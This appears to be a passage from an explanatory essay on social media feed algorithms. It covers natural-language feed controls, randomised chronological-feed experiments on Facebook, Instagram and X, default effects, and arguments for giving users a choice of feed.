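Relying on users' explicit requests would probably help someone who lingers on distressing videos without wanting more of them. It would do less for a teenager with an eating disorder who asks for dieting tips. To protect that teenager, somebody else has to decide that a stream of dieting videos is harmful, whatever the teenager says.

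### Instructions to Facebook in plain words

Platforms have begun to accept more detailed instructions than a choice between two feeds. On 13 October 2026, Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe in their own words what they want to see. Trattner (2026) explains in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that large language models interpret the request and that recommendations can change within the same session. A user can ask for fewer disaster videos but keep their local newspaper, which would be hard to specify with on/off switches.

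Meta also says that it combines these instructions with its existing signals, so an instruction can conflict with what the user does next. In this invented example, Ines has watched many videos of floods and fires. Her score for the topic is 6, and her feed recommends these videos whenever the score is above zero. When she asks to see none of them, her score drops by 10 points, but each one she later watches to the end adds 2. The last column shows what would happen if the platform treated her request as a firm rule for 30 days.

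| Event | Score | Recommended if her request is one signal among others? | Recommended under a 30-day rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before her request | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| She asks for no disaster videos | −4 | No | No |
| She watches one that a friend sent | −2 | No | No |
| She watches one from her local newspaper | 0 | No | No |
| She watches one about her sister's town | 2 | Yes | No |

In the third column, the recommender overrides her deliberate request to remove a topic because she watched three videos. She had good reasons to watch them, and she may never find out why the topic came back.

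Trattner proposes that a pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the user changes it, while softer requests to "show less" could adapt to behaviour. This seems right because people often ask for a pause when they expect to be tempted, and treating the first lapse as a change of mind would defeat the purpose. Some people do change their minds. Someone who asks for no football in June may be watching every match of a tournament in July, and a feed that kept to the old instruction would seem broken. But that person can withdraw the instruction, or the app can ask whether they still mean it.

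Resetting the whole feed doesn't solve this problem. Instagram offers a reset, but the app immediately starts learning from the user's behaviour again. TikTok lets users reduce how often a topic appears, but says this won't remove it entirely.

### What happened when researchers removed personalisation

Two large experiments have tested the effects of a chronological feed. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Andrew Guess and colleagues, 2023) reports the first, which the researchers conducted with Meta on 23,391 consenting Facebook users and 21,373 consenting Instagram users in the United States. For three months around the 2020 presidential election, a random group saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual ranking.

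People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram. On Facebook, the share of political posts they saw rose by about 15 per cent. The share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, though from a low level, while the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half. They also saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The chronological feed did not significantly change how polarised they were, what they knew about politics or the other main attitudes in the study.

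The rise in untrustworthy sources may not be typical. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues showed that Meta introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment. These reduced misinformation in the usual feed, which made the chronological feed look worse by comparison. Even so, the result is a problem for one argument for an off switch. In Scimex's *Proposed 'My feed, my way' laws* (2026), the public health researcher Brooke Nickel welcomes the Australian plan because it could protect people from misleading health claims, but a chronological feed does this only if the accounts they follow are reliable.

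Germain Gauthier and colleagues ran the second experiment on X in 2023 and published it in *Nature* as *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They randomly assigned almost 5,000 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. The algorithmic feed showed more conservative posts and fewer posts from traditional news organisations.

People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became somewhat more conservative on current issues. For example, they were about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime, and about 7 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president. People who moved the other way showed no comparable change. Neither move significantly affected party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

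The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed because people still followed them after the algorithm was switched off. This could plausibly explain why the Facebook and Instagram experiment found no effect on attitudes, since its participants were also leaving a ranking they had used for years. But the platforms and periods also differed, so other explanations are possible.

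If the explanation is right, a right to switch off a feed comes too late for many existing users, because the accounts they follow already reflect the old ranking. It might matter more for new users, who will also receive the Australian notification. But most people on X who started with the chronological feed had chosen it, and they may have responded differently from someone opening their first account.

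### How many people would switch

People tend to keep whatever setting they are given. The best-known evidence comes from American workplace pensions. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001) that when one company enrolled new employees in its pension plan automatically, 86 per cent took part, compared with 49 per cent of similar employees who had the same choice but had to sign up.

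People see a feed every day, unlike a pension, and can tell at once if they dislike it. There is less direct evidence about feeds. Fabbri reports that in August 2025, more than a year after the largest platforms first had to offer a feed without profiling, the European Commission was looking for outside experts to find out how often people use such options. Fabbri also asks whether people will use the extra control that Bits of Freedom won for them.

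How people are offered the choice probably matters a great deal. A setting that resets itself, as Meta's did, will keep few users even if many people would like it. Asking everyone directly can have a large effect. Gabriel Carroll and colleagues, in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), studied a company that required new employees to state whether they wanted to join its pension plan. Enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to take the initiative. If platforms can't preselect an answer, the Australian notification resembles this design and would be a much better guide to what people want than a menu option is.

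Many people might still keep the personalised feed, or return to it after a dull week without it. Participants in the 2020 experiment used Facebook and Instagram less when their feed was chronological, and some spent more time on competing apps. Personalisation is useful to people who follow hundreds of accounts and have ten minutes to spare.

### A followed feed is not a sample of society

Even if everyone switched to a chronological feed, the new feeds would not represent the population. Angus, Burgess and Third (2026), in *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix*, argue that a chronological feed still has rules about what to include and how to order it. People mostly follow accounts because they know, like or agree with them, so each feed would represent the user's acquaintances and favourites.

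A chronological feed doesn't represent the accounts a person follows evenly, because it favours whoever posts most. Suppose someone follows 100 accounts, of which ten post 20 times a day and the other 90 post once. The feed then contains 290 posts a day, and 200 of them, or 69 per cent, come from those ten accounts. Unlike a strictly chronological feed, an algorithm can rank prolific accounts lower, as the "diversified extremity" feed on Bluesky did.

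A followed feed can still be better in some respects. X users who switch to it avoid the rightward lean that the audit with synthetic accounts found in the For You feed, at least until the accounts they follow start to reflect that lean. On Facebook, the chronological feed also showed people more content from moderate and mixed sources. These are reasons to offer the choice, but neither platform designed its chronological feed to show a fair mix of views, and another platform's might have the opposite effects.

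### People who cannot switch the feed

The right belongs to the person looking at the list. A woman ranked 60th by a recruiter's search tool can't change the recruiter's settings, and a Black user whom a dating app rarely shows to anyone gains nothing from a new control over the profiles they see.

For creators, a feed based on follows can be worse than a personalised one. Established stars keep all their followers, but a singer with no followers yet won't appear in anyone's followed feed. A recommender can at least play the singer's song to a few likely listeners. Groups that had less exposure in the past have fewer followers now, and a feed based on follows continues that disadvantage.

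If few users switch, the group gains little exposure even when the alternative feed is better for it. Suppose the group receives 10 per cent of the places in personalised feeds and would receive 20 per cent in the alternative. If everybody sees the same number of posts and one user in twenty switches, the group's overall share rises only to 10.5 per cent. If one in four switches, it rises to 12.5 per cent. The people who switch may also be those who already looked for the group's work.

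National content laws, such as Quebec's, start from the opposite end and can secure a place for a language whatever individual listeners choose.

### The case for leaving the decision to users

All this counts against presenting the right as a way to make feeds representative, but its defenders can reply that it has a different purpose. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated the choice of feed as part of users' freedom to gather information, which is part of freedom of expression. People can have a good claim to decide how they get their news even if their decisions don't make society more tolerant or any group more visible. The right can also be worth keeping if few people use it, just as patients should keep the right to see their medical records even though few ask to.

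The right also protects people from a company they have reason to distrust. Users can't see the weights behind a ranking, and the company can change them overnight. A feed of followed accounts in date order is much easier to check, because a user can open a friend's page and see whether the feed has left anything out. If enough people are willing to switch to that feed, the company has more reason to keep the personalised one tolerable. That pressure is weak while the alternative is hidden or inconvenient, so the Dutch court's orders matter even though the changes to an app's menus are modest.

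Distrust of governments supports the same conclusion. Taylor called the Australian law "a blank check for political censorship", and the American ambassador warned that vague definitions of harm would push platforms to remove lawful speech. Those objections have some force against a general duty to prevent harm, but very little against a choice of feed, which doesn't require an official list of good or bad posts. The US Embassy did object to "forced chronological feeds", though a law that lets people pick either version doesn't force a chronological feed on them. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, argued for the choice by telling Parliament that Australians could now decide instead of "someone in the United States".

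The TikTok case gives more reason for caution. Officials judge that certain legal videos are harmful in large numbers, and they keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. They may well be right about the videos, but a less trustworthy government could use the same kind of power to make posts about a protest appear less often in people's feeds.

Autonomy is a weaker defence when users have poor options. Angus and colleagues argue that two feeds designed by the platform give people only limited control. They suggest letting users put their favourite accounts first or name sources they value, and point to feeds that users design and share on Bluesky. On a service like that, a user could choose a feed from a public broadcaster, one that favours posts both parties approve of, or one that promotes local musicians. The platform and the government would not have to agree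 on an aim, and users who wanted more variety could get it without having to find it post by post.

Most people would probably still use the feed that opens first. Trattner accepts that better controls can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings. The company therefore remains responsible for its default feed, and letting users leave it does not settle what the company owes to people who rarely or never appear in it.
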